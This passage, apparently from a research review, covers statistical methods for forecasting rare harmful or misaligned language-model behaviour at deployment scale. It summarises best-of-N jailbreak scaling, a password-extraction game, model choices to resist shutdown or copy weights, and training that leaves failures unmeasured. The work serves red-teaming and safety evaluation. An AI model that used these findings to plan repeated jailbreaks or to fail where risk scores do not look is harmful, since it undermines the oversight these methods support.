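For worst-query risk, an error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. Still, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were decent, falling within a factor of ten of the actual value. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500, which is too far off to be useful.

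Averaged over all deployment sizes, the error of the Gumbel-tail method fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the error of the log-normal method only fell from 2.4 to 2.3. With 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000, however, the log-normal method was slightly more accurate. The ten highest of 100 scores make up a tenth of the sample, which may be too much to count as the tail. Anthropic's summary of the results highlights forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, of which 86% were within a factor of ten.

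The direction of the error also matters, because overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal forecasts in 72%, often by larger amounts. Jones and colleagues compare these rates with the 50% they expect from an unbiased method. But the Gumbel-tail method forecasts a return level, and the highest of n scores exceeds the true return level 63% of the time, so the method's tendency to overestimate is stronger than it appears when compared with 50%. This tendency does not hold everywhere. On real user prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum later found underestimates for all eleven models they tested.

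In this experiment, the models rarely gave the exact prepared answer, so the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. The results support a roughly straight line among very small probabilities, but they provide little evidence about whether the line continues toward the endpoint at 1, where failure is nearly certain.

### How often, and whether at all

To forecast the *behavior frequency*, the team finds the n at which the fitted line reaches a chosen probability threshold, and takes 1/n as the frequency. In the worked example, the line reaches a probability of 0.5 at n = 540,000, so one query in 540,000 should fail at least half the time.

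The prepared answers were too improbable for this test, so Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of the key term given the query and the preceding words of the answer. These probabilities are higher, but an attacker could exploit them only on a system that lets users write the beginning of the model's answer. The thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and they made forecasts only for behaviors rarer than one in m.

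The log-normal method did far worse here than on worst-query risk, with an average error of 3.7 powers of ten against 0.8 for the Gumbel-tail method. A moderate error in the score can become a large error in the frequency, as the example shows. At a million queries, the straight line and the normal curve give fairly close probabilities, 0.56 and 0.36. But the normal curve doesn't reach 0.5 until about nine million queries, so its frequency is 16 times lower than the straight line's.

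The log-normal method's error rose from 3.3 with 100 test queries to 4.0 with 1,000. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the Gumbel-tail method's error, to about 0.4, but hardly changed the log-normal method's error. So about half of the Gumbel-tail error came from chance differences between test sets, while the log-normal error came mostly from fitting the wrong curve.

To forecast the *aggregate risk*, the team simulates a deployment by drawing n random ranks between 0 and 1 and converting each into an elicitation probability. Ranks below 1 − 1/m get the corresponding value from the test sample, and higher ranks get a value from the fitted line. The team then applies the formula for the probability of at least one failure. In the worked example, about 100 of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability above 0.01, and the fitted line implies an average of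 about 0.045 among them. These queries alone should produce four or five failures, so the aggregate risk is about 99%, although the forecast for the single riskiest query is only 0.32.

Jones and colleagues tested deployments of up to 500,000 queries this way, drawing repeatedly from the 100,000 they had. The simulated deployments therefore contain no queries rarer than one in 100,000, and the "actual" risk is slightly too low for deployments of more than 100,000 queries.

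### Counting every correct answer

Because the probability of one prepared answer is only a proxy, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling. They drew 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers per query for topics with very few successes, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key term anywhere. They included only topics in which no query had reached a probability of 0.5 in a first trial of 100.

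The highest scores often lay close to a straight line here too. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test gave an error of 0.47. The log-normal method could not be used as a baseline because too many queries had produced no harmful answer, which gave them an infinitely low score.

These errors are not comparable to the much larger ones for the prepared answers. When the actual probability is 0.8, a forecast can be too high by a factor of at most 1.25. The deployments were also smaller, with 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

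A developer cares most about cases in which the test looks safe but the deployment is not. The forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of the cases where the highest probability was below 0.5 in the test and above 0.5 in deployment. This warning rate is useful, but the share of false alarms matters just as much, because a method that always forecast above 0.5 would catch every such case.

### Forecasts of misaligned answers

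Jones and colleagues also applied the method without an attacker, by varying the system prompt, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for different domains and tones, such as a patient medical assistant or an authoritative legal one. Each preceded a question with two answer options, one of which was misaligned. Across 107 questions, the misaligned option was to seek power, resist shutdown, or copy the model's own weights or other important information to an outside location. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model would choose that option.

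On single questions, the Gumbel-tail method's average absolute error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. On questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18. These harder cases matter more, because in the others the test has already revealed the problem.

The Gumbel-tail method lost its advantage when the team combined the answers to ten questions into one score for each system prompt. Its average absolute error was then 0.07, compared with 0.06 for the log-normal method. Some of these scores were averages, which tend toward a normal distribution, and this may explain why the log-normal method did as well. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were still too low less often, in 22% of cases compared with 80% for the log-normal forecasts.

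These probabilities, unlike those of the prepared answers, reach the upper part of the scale, where the assumed endpoint matters. For the share of system prompts that push a model past 0.5, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of about eleven on average, and the log-normal forecasts by more than 10,000. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions are few and synthetic, and that a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

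### Dividing a red-teaming budget

A forecast that gets the level of risk wrong can still be useful if it ranks the options correctly. Suppose a red team wants to find the riskiest query it can, and can generate queries with either a cheap model or a better, more expensive one. Jones and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and assumed that a Sonnet query costs 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query. The team tests 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, then forecasts whether the riskiest query will come from n Haiku queries or from the smaller number of Sonnet queries that the same money would buy.

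In one case, Sonnet's queries were riskier than Haiku's at every sample size and their risk rose faster, but ten times as many Haiku queries produced the higher maximum, as the forecast predicted. Over all 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

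The gain of nine percentage points is modest, and the 223 combinations are not independent tests because they reuse the same queries. The overestimation also grows as the forecast extrapolates further. Because the same budget buys more Haiku queries, the Haiku forecast always extrapolates 10 to 100 times further, which should bias the choice toward Haiku.

Jones and colleagues also propose running the forecast during deployment, with queries from users in place of generated test queries. As queries come in, a developer can add their scores to the sample, check whether the highest scores still follow the line, and estimate how much longer the model can run before a failure becomes likely.

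## How risk grows when an attacker can try again

The Gumbel-tail method extrapolates from tested queries to a larger number of queries. An attacker who wants one particular harmful answer can also keep trying, drawing a new sample or slightly changing the prompt each time. To forecast this risk, we need the share of harmful requests on a list that succeed within N attempts each. Red teams can measure this share for small N, as Anthropic does for up to fifteen prompt injections, but a persistent attacker may make thousands of attempts.

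Let θ be the probability that one attempt at a given goal succeeds. It is the elicitation probability averaged over the prompt variations that the attacker draws from. If attempts are independent and θ stays fixed, which excludes attackers who learn between attempts, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. The share of goals still unbroken is the average over all goals:

U(N) = average of (1 − θ)ᴺ

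If θ were 4.8% for every goal, fewer than 1% of goals would still be unmet after 100 attempts. If θ varies around the same average, more goals remain unmet, because the attacker achieves the easy ones early and is left with the hard ones.

### Why the unbroken share can follow a power law

For small θ, (1 − θ)ᴺ is close to e^(−Nθ). After N attempts, goals with θ far above 1/N have almost all fallen, and goals with θ far below 1/N are almost all intact. U(N) is therefore roughly the share of goals with θ below 1/N. Suppose that for small ε the share of goals with θ below ε is Cε^α, for some constants C and α. Integrating by parts gives

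U(N) ≈ ∫ N e^(−Nε) · Cε^α dε = C·Γ(1 + α)·N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by 10^α.

A goal's difficulty can be measured by the average number of attempts it takes, 1/θ. The share of goals with difficulty above t is the share with θ below 1/t, which is Ct^(−α). Difficulty therefore has a Pareto tail, of the Fréchet type, with tail index ξ = 1/α. For α = 0.5, ξ = 2, and the tail is so heavy that the average difficulty is infinite. A heavy tail helps the developer here, because it means that some goals take a very large number of attempts.

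The power law was observed before it was explained. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, varying the prompt at random each time. For most models, −log(success rate) fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts, N. Once most requests have been answered, −log(success rate) nearly equals the share that haven't, so this is the same law. Power laws fitted to the first 1,000 text attempts predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but they were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

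*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines how the average failure rate across goals can follow a power law when the rate on each goal falls exponentially. It proves that, under mild conditions, this happens with exponent α if and only if the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(α−1), which is the condition used above. The paper's exponents for six of the models that Hughes and colleagues attacked range from 0.26 to 0.49. The exception, Llama 3 8B, supports the explanation. Every request to it succeeded within the allowed attempts, so it had no very hard goals, and its share of unbroken goals fell faster than any power law.

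Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that such distributions arise partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers find power laws more interesting to report. If so, α depends on the choice of goals as well as on the model. A developer can't assume that an exponent measured on HarmBench holds for real attackers' goals.

### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, whose density on the range from 0 to 1 is proportional to θ^(α−1)·(1 − θ)^(β−1). The parameter α governs the hard goals near zero, and β the easy ones. The unbroken share then has an exact formula and a simple approximation for large N:

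U(N) = Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 10, the success rate after one attempt is the average of θ, which is α/(α + β) = 0.5/10.5, or 4.8%. The factor Γ(10.5)/Γ(10) is 3.12, so after 1,000 attempts the unbroken share is about 3.12/√1,000, or 10%. The exact formula gives success rates of 30% after ten attempts, 70% after 100 and 90% after 1,000.

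The progress slows because each failure is evidence that the goal is hard. After j failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). In the example, this probability falls from 4.8% to 0.45% after 100 failures. An attacker who would accept any goal on the list does better by picking a new one at random each time. The success probability then stays at 4.8% per attempt, and the aggregate risk, which is the probability that at least one of 100 attempts works, is 99%.

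To estimate α and β, a team makes n attempts at each goal and counts the successes k. Under the model these counts follow a *beta-binomial* distribution:

Pr(k successes) = (n choose k) · B(k + α, n − k + β)/B(α, β)

where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). The estimates are the values of α and β that make the observed counts most likely. This matters most for goals with no successes. Zero out of 100 doesn't count as θ = 0 but as a result that any small θ could have produced. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already proposed the same fit, and pointed out that it still works when some goals get more attempts than others. They recommend spending most of the budget on the goals that have resisted so far, since those determine the success rate at large N.

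For the forecast, Feng and colleagues mostly start from the unbroken share measured after n attempts and take only α from the fit:

U(N) ≈ U(n)·(n/N)^α

The test covered all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges on the 159 requests. Forecasts of the success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, had an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The baseline's error was 12.0 points, but it was a weak baseline because it treated every request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

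Measuring error in percentage points also makes a forecast look more accurate than it is when attacks succeed on almost every request. The true success rate was above 98% in five of the twelve combinations. In one of them, it was 98.7% and the forecast was 96.4%. The error was only 2.3 points, but the predicted share of unbroken requests was nearly three times the true share (3.6% versus 1.3%). The forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, the same bias that Hughes and colleagues saw.

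The experiments also show why single-attempt success rates are a poor basis for comparison. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted parameters imply a first-attempt success rate of about 27% for one attack and 15% for another. The second attack overtook the first at 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it had broken 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the first. The second attack's α was 0.37 and the first's was 0.16. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but under their formula a small α makes it grow slowly.) If 30% of goals remain unbroken after 100 attempts each, an attacker needs about 3,600 attempts per goal to break 95% of all the goals when α = 0.5, and about 130,000 when α = 0.25.

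### A rival without a fixed exponent

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that there is no power law. The paper uses a *trap model* from the physics of glasses, in which a particle must cross an energy barrier to escape, and the probability of escape falls exponentially with the barrier's height. Each request has a baseline barrier, whose height is normally distributed across requests. Each variation of the prompt adds a random barrier, whose typical height is log-normally distributed across requests. The combined barrier of a request, E = −log θ, is then approximately normal, which makes θ approximately log-normal.

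When θ is log-normal, the number of very hard goals shrinks faster than any power of θ as θ approaches zero, so the unbroken share falls faster than a power law in N, with an exponent that grows roughly in proportion to log N. The difficulty 1/θ is also log-normal, which puts it in the Gumbel type with ξ = 0, whereas the Beta model with α = 0.5 has ξ = 2. The two models therefore imply different tail indices for difficulty, the same kind of difference that made the return levels of severity scores so uncertain.

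Biroli tested the three forecasts on 400 harmful requests to two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, varying each request by adding random noise to the prompt's numerical representation. All three forecasts used at most 100 variations of each request and were checked against a separate run of 10,000 variations. The table shows the typical factor by which each forecast of the unbroken share was off, for N between 100 and 10,000. Under the strict labels, an answer counts as harmful only if two judges agree that it is.

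| Target and labels | Trap model | Beta model | Plain power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, main judge | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, strict labels | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, main judge | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, strict labels | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The trap model does best in every row, and it also did best when Biroli fitted the models to half of the requests and forecast the other half. On the 7B model, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. The Beta model's exponent also rises at first, so a rise alone would not refute that model. In the example with α = 0.5, the exponent averages 0.13 over the first tenfold increase in attempts and 0.48 over the third. The Beta exponent then levels off, but the measured exponent showed no sign of doing so by 3,000 attempts.

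However, Biroli fitted the trap model to 30,000 answers per request, not 100, with 300 answers for each of the 100 variations. That is enough to measure θ fairly directly for most requests, so the forecast for 10,000 attempts depended much less on the assumed shape of the tail than a forecast from 100 single answers would.

Success can also accelerate because the list of goals is finite. U(N) is then a sum of exponentials, and once N is large enough to break even the hardest goal, that goal alone determines the curve, which then falls exponentially. Biroli suggests that this explains reports of a switch from power-law to exponential behavior. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports such a switch but attributes it to injecting adversarial text into the prompt, which the length of the list does not obviously explain.

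The other is the judge. If it raises false alarms at a rate of f, every measured θ stays above about f, so the measured unbroken share falls at least as fast as e^(−fN). With f = 0.1%, practically every goal will seem broken after 10,000 attempts, however safe the model is. Biroli checked 500 answers by hand and found that only about 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful. That judge's labels showed all 400 requests to the 3B model breaking within 10,000 attempts, while the strict labels for the same answers showed 39 that never broke. The forecasts of Hughes and Feng and their colleagues may therefore have been too low because the true exponent rises, because the judges raised false alarms, or both.

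### What a hundred attempts can't distinguish

Comparing the Beta example with a log-normal distribution chosen to match it after 10 and 100 attempts shows how far the forecasts can diverge. The log-normal's barriers have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.77, close to the 4.4 and 1.76 that Biroli estimated for the 7B model with the main judge.

| Attempts per goal | Unbroken, Beta model | Unbroken, log-normal model |
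|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | 0.24% |
| 1 million | 0.31% | 0.00001% |

Over the first 100 attempts, the Beta and log-normal models differ visibly only at the first attempt. That difference comes from the easiest goals, which are irrelevant to the forecast. Both models leave about 47 of the 159 goals unbroken after 100 attempts. The forecast depends on how θ varies among those 47, and 100 failures on each contain almost no information about that. After 1,000 attempts, about 16 goals should remain unbroken under the Beta model and 8 under the log-normal, a gap of roughly two standard errors. A team that wants to tell the models apart should therefore put its remaining attempts into the unbroken goals, as Kazdan and colleagues advise.

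A confidence interval for α does not account for this kind of error. If α in the example could be between 0.4 and 0.6, the Beta forecast would range from about 0.1% to 0.7% unbroken after a million attempts. The log-normal forecast is below that range by a factor of more than 10,000.

The unbroken share may also fall more slowly than a fitted power law predicts. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of a share that is the sum of two power laws, a large one that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. If the share after N attempts is 0.98/N^0.5 + 0.02/N^0.1, the first term still makes up almost 90% of the total after 100 attempts, and a fit would find an exponent near 0.5. Extrapolating with that exponent gives 0.1% unbroken after a million attempts, but the true share is 0.6%, because most of the goals still unbroken by then belong to a small group that is much harder to break.

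Some goals may never break. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that many goals survived all 100 attempts, so it added a group of goals with θ = 0 to the Beta model. The extended model still did not fit, because some goals broke on nearly every attempt while many others rarely broke. Feng and colleagues describe the same extension, which makes the success rate level off below 100%. But by the rule of three, 100 failed attempts show only that θ is probably below 3%. Some goals in the θ = 0 group may break after a thousand attempts, and assuming they never will is risky in a safety forecast.

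The models are hardest to tell apart when the target resists well. In a further test on 200 HarmBench requests with the strict labels, 135 requests were still unbroken after all 1,950 attempts, and the trap model, the Beta model and the plain power law all predicted the unbroken share to within 10%. This result is reassuring about the next few thousand attempts, but it doesn't help us choose among the models' forecasts for a million.

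## How far a tail can be extrapolated and whether the forecasts are calibrated

Two curves can match at every test result and still differ by orders of magnitude at deployment scale, so a forecast is of little use unless the developer knows how wrong it may be. The Gumbel-tail method extends a straight line through the ten highest elicitation scores, and Schwarzer and Niekum split its error into three terms.

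### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

Let the *depth* of a score be −log S, where S is the share of queries that score higher. One query in a thousand lies at depth 6.9 and one in a million at depth 13.8. On a plot of score against depth, an exponential tail is a straight line whose slope is the scale σ. The error of the forecast is then roughly

forecast − highest deployment score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

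The *rank term* is sampling noise. A team knows its test scores but not their true depths, so it assigns the i-th highest of m scores the depth −log[i/(m + 1)]. The true depth of the i-th highest score varies from one test to the next, which tilts and shifts the fitted line. If the tail is exactly exponential, the rank term is the only error.

The *curvature term* appears when the tail is not straight. In a tail lighter than exponential, such as the normal, scores rise more and more slowly with depth, so the line overestimates them. In a heavier tail, scores rise faster and faster, so the line underestimates them.

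The *occupancy term* appears when the test happens to miss a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment and scores higher than everything else. It always makes the forecast too low. If the rare kind makes up a share ε of all queries, the probability that the test misses it and the deployment doesn't is

(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

For a kind that makes up one query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries and a deployment of 100,000, this is 90%.

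The split works well if the tail's slope changes slowly with depth, but for Pareto tails and tails with an upper limit, it leaves a remainder about as large as the rank term.

### Why the plotting positions push the forecast up

The method assigns the highest of 1,000 scores its average survival, 1/1,001, and therefore a depth of log 1,001, or 6.9. Because the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of the average, the highest score's average depth is 7.5, or 0.58 more than its assigned depth. For the tenth highest score, the gap is only 0.05. The method therefore places the top scores at too shallow a depth, especially the very highest, which makes the line too high and too steep. The direction of the regression makes it steeper still. However, the team reads the line at depth log n, which lowers the forecast because the highest of n scores lies 0.58 deeper on average.

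With ten scores in the fit, the net effect is positive at every deployment size above the test size. The table gives this effect for a large test and an exponential tail. The last column shows how many queries it would take to produce, on average, the forecast score.

| n/m | Average overshoot | Deployment size that fits the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28σ | 1.3n |
| 10 | 0.79σ | 2.2n |
| 100 | 1.53σ | 4.6n |
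| 1,000 | 2.26σ | 9.6n |

In the earlier two-point example, σ was 0.30 and the deployment was a hundred times as large as the test. Subtracting 1.53σ would lower that forecast from 0.32 to 0.16. This bias is probably one reason Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

Other plotting positions nearly remove the bias. With (i − 0.44)/(m + 0.12), a formula from 1963, the average error lies between −0.42σ and +0.20σ across 49 combinations of fit size and deployment ratio. But for 44 test queries and 891 deployment queries, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that bias contributes only 1.0σ² of the rank term's mean squared error of 10.4σ². They also prove that any forecast from the ten highest scores that shifts and scales with those scores has a mean squared error of at least 5.1σ². Even with a perfectly exponential tail and the best such method, the typical error is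 therefore more than 2σ.

Fitting the line to more scores reduces the noise but brings in lower, more ordinary scores, where the tail may not follow a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. When they scored replies by length, the average error stayed close to the theoretical rank term up to about 80 scores, where both change from positive to negative. When they scored replies by how improbable the words were, the average error grew from about one slope unit (the local equivalent of σ) with 10 scores to almost seven with 500.

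### Which way real forecasts err

Schwarzer and Niekum found the underestimates for all eleven language models using WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt based on the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. They drew 44 test prompts and a larger deployment set at random, 200 times for each combination of sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the actual highest probability was typically 8 to 46 times the forecast for the six Qwen3 models and 5 to 246 times for the five Gemma 3 models. Forecasts were neither consistently better nor consistently worse for larger models.

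These factors are worse than typical because each comes from the deployment size at which that model's forecast was lowest relative to the truth. Ten scores are also almost a quarter of a 44-prompt test, too large a share to represent a tail well. In larger tests, the direction of the error varied. For a nearly identical score on Qwen3-0.6B, with a deployment ten times the size of the test, the average error was −2.5 slope units with 1,000 test prompts, +0.4 with 5,000 and +3.4 with 25,000. Reply length and a toxicity rating gave overestimates at all three sizes. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that these scores have an upper limit, which the highest deployment scores approach while the line continues past it, but their checks were too noisy to confirm this. A developer can't assume that the method errs on the safe side, or that a larger test will leave the direction of the error unchanged.

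A *password game* tests the occupancy term in isolation. The system prompt gives Qwen3-0.6B a secret password and tells the model not to reveal it. Each query is an attempt to extract the password, and its score is based on the probability that the password is the first token of the reply. Most queries follow four families of moderately effective templates. Only 3 in each set of 935 (0.32%) end in a string of tokens that an optimizer has tuned to extract the password. A random test set of 44 queries contains none of the three 87% of the time, while the deployment set of the other 891 almost always contains at least one. The forecast was typically off by a factor of more than 50.

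The errors grew when the test prompts came only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts only from the others. The forecast was then too low in 67 of 70 cases, typically by a factor of several thousand. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a team can't rule out such cases by checking that its test queries resemble the deployment queries under the usual measures of similarity. In their construction, the test scores follow an exponential distribution with σ = 1. The deployment scores follow the same distribution, except that a share 2/n of them come from a copy shifted up by log n + D. With n = 1 million and D = 10, the two distributions are almost identical by two standard measures, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.00004 and a Wasserstein distance below 0.00005. Yet the level that one query in a million exceeds is 13.8 in the test distribution and more than 23.8 in the deployment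 distribution. D can be arbitrarily large if n is large enough.

A bound on the tail itself does help. If a team can argue that deployment queries are at most ρ times as likely as test queries to exceed any high score, forecasting for ρn queries instead of n covers the difference between the two sources, but not the other errors.

### Training the model to fit the forecast

No forecaster can predict how an unseen kind of input will score if the common inputs carry no information about those scores. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They take a large set of scored queries, split it at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error. They then repeat the process with a new random split. A penalty keeps the model's behavior on other prompts close to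 the original.

Training a model to make its failures easier to forecast can also make it fail more often. In an early run, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore discards every adjustment that would directly raise a query's risk score. In the password game, it reduced the typical forecast error on new passwords from a factor of 57 to a factor of about 1.8. Training that lowered the leak probabilities without regard to the forecast made the model about as safe but left a much larger forecast error. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid, and layouts with traps were too rare to appear in most tests. Ordinary training for higher reward improved the forecast as much as the new method did in this experiment.

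Some of the gain comes from squeezing the scores together, which improves the forecast even if the tail is no straighter, because all the error terms shrink with σ. On a harder version of the password game, the main method reduced the squared error 185-fold, but after a correction for squeezing, the error was about five times as large as before training. A gentler variant limits both the squeezing and how far each score moves. It reduced the squared error only 4.4-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on toxic WildChat prompts, but most of that gain remained after the correction.

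In the first attempts on WildChat, the penalty was computed on the wrong token of the reply, and the trained models answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. Forecasts of their behavior still improved, because replies with almost no content are easy to predict. Once the penalty was computed on the correct token, 79 of the gentler variant's 80 replies to ordinary prompts were normal.

Training against a risk score can also teach a model to fail in ways the score does not measure. In the password game, the model could learn to reveal the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum searched the first 64 tokens of 8,064 replies from each version of a four-billion-parameter model. The untrained model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of which leaked it only after the first token, and the trained model never leaked it. This search checks for only one loophole, which they had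 thought of in advance. The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters. The training also needs a deployment-sized set of scored queries, so it can't prepare a model for kinds of input that nobody has collected.

### How far is too far?

Suppose a tail has a positive ξ, and k test scores lie above the threshold u, which a share ζ of all queries exceeds. For high levels, the return level is then close to

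xₙ = u · (nζ)^ξ

This is the Weissman estimator. The product nζ, the number of deployment queries expected above the threshold, measures the distance of the extrapolation. Since ξ is an exponent, an error of δ in ξ multiplies the return level by (nζ)^δ. With the Hill estimator's standard error, the relative error of the return level is about

ξ · log(nζ)/√k

The relative error tends to zero as the sample grows if log(nζ)/√k tends to zero and the tail approaches its Pareto shape fast enough. Girard attributes the limit theorem for this estimator to Laurens de Haan and Ana Ferreira's 2006 textbook. *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression* (2024) gives the same rate, and *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) extends the condition to data in which some values are cut off.

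The condition looks easy to meet, because the extrapolation distance enters only through its logarithm. With 2,000 test queries, 100 of them above the threshold, and ξ = 0.2, the relative error is 22% for a deployment of a million queries and 35% for a billion.

But these figures depend on the Hill estimator's assumption of an exact Pareto tail. Scores on a logit or elicitation scale usually have ξ near zero, and a team that estimates both ξ and σ then faces an error that grows roughly with the square of the logarithm. With L = log(nζ), the large-sample standard error of the return level at ξ = 0 is

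(σL/√k) · √(L²/4 − L + 2)

In the example with a million queries, L is 10.8. The return level is 10.8σ above the threshold, with a standard error of 4.9σ. Fixing ξ at zero, as the Gumbel-tail method does, would reduce the standard error to σL/√k, or 1.1σ, but would bias the estimate if the tail is curved.

Albert, Dutfoy and Girard (2020) study that bias in *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error*. They treat extrapolation as a first-order Taylor expansion. The method extends a straight line from the tail's level and slope at one depth, and the error is the difference between that line and the actual curve. This error exists even with unlimited data, for instance when scores follow a standard normal distribution and a team knows exactly the level that 1% of queries exceed and the slope there.

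| Extrapolation to one query in | Straight line | True level | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.05 | 3.72 | 9% |
| 1 million | 5.78 | 4.75 | 22% |
| 1 billion | 8.37 | 6.00 | 40% |

Albert and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which this relative error goes to zero as the sample grows. The error behaves the same way for all distributions of the Fréchet type when the Weissman estimator is used, but with the exponential tail it can differ between distributions of the Gumbel type, which the conditions divide into three groups.

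In related work for the French electricity company EDF, *Extrapolation limits of extreme-value methods for return-levels estimation* estimates the extrapolation error from the highest observations, then computes how far an analyst can extrapolate before the error exceeds a chosen limit. For the flow of the river Rhône, this greatly restricts the range of extrapolation. A red team could apply the same method to its own scores and report the largest deployment its forecast can support.

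Other statisticians replace the tail model. De Valk and Cai (2018), in *A high quantile estimator based on the log-generalized Weibull tail limit*, warn that the GPD can be severely biased at probabilities far below 1/m, where red teams want to use it. Their alternative assumes a regular pattern in the logarithms of the scores. Albert, Dutfoy and colleagues (2020), in *An extreme quantile estimator for the log-generalized Weibull-tail model*, say that an assumption of this kind allows extrapolation further into the tail in some situations.

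### What it is worth to know the distribution

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the shape of the distribution. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many samples it takes to estimate a small probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence. Counting how often the event occurs takes about 480/p samples, or 480 million for p = one in a million. If the distribution is known to be exponential and only its scale is unknown, the number grows with the square of log(1/p), and the paper's bound for the same p is about 150,000. The same growth rate holds for normal and Pareto distributions with unknown parameters. Estimating p to within a factor of ten would take only about 140 samples from an exponential distribution.

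The savings in samples disappear when the team has to estimate the GPD from data. In simulations with ξ = 0.5, a standard GPD procedure needed more samples than plain counting for probabilities of one in a million or higher. For another heavy-tailed distribution, the estimate of a one-in-a-million probability was still not within 10% of the truth after more than a billion samples, whatever the threshold. Choosing the wrong family of distributions can also cause large errors. For one data set with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, a normal distribution and a GPD gave probabilities of exceeding 16.3 that differed by a factor of 1,000.

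Ahn and colleagues conclude that counting may be preferable even for events as rare as one in a million. This advice is sound for a simulation that can produce hundreds of millions of samples, but a red team with 1,000 scored queries has too few to count events that rare. In a simulation in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021), the sample's own quantiles were strongly biased once the expected number of exceedances fell below one, whereas extrapolated quantiles were almost unbiased. It is also far easier to be right within a factor of ten than within 10%.

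### Intervals for a return level

There are four common ways to put an interval around a return level.

The *delta method* computes a standard error from the slopes of the return-level formula, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. In the example above, with L = 10.8, the interval runs from 1.2σ to 20.4σ above the threshold. For only 2,000 queries, the same method gives an interval from 3.1σ to 6.1σ. The lower limit therefore falls as the deployment grows, which is absurd because the return level itself cannot fall. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) warns of this contradiction. The upper limit is more dangerous because it can be too low, since the interval is symmetric but the return level can be much further above its estimate than below it.

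A *profile likelihood* interval doesn't have to be symmetric around the estimate. For each candidate return level, the analyst finds the values of the other parameters that best fit the data. The 95% interval contains the candidates whose log-likelihood is then within 1.92 of the maximum. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, applied this method to daily rainfall at an airport in Venezuela, with 142 days above the threshold. They estimated the median of the 50-year maximum at 148 mm, with a 95% interval from 109 to 247 mm, which extends about two and a half times as far above the estimate as below it.

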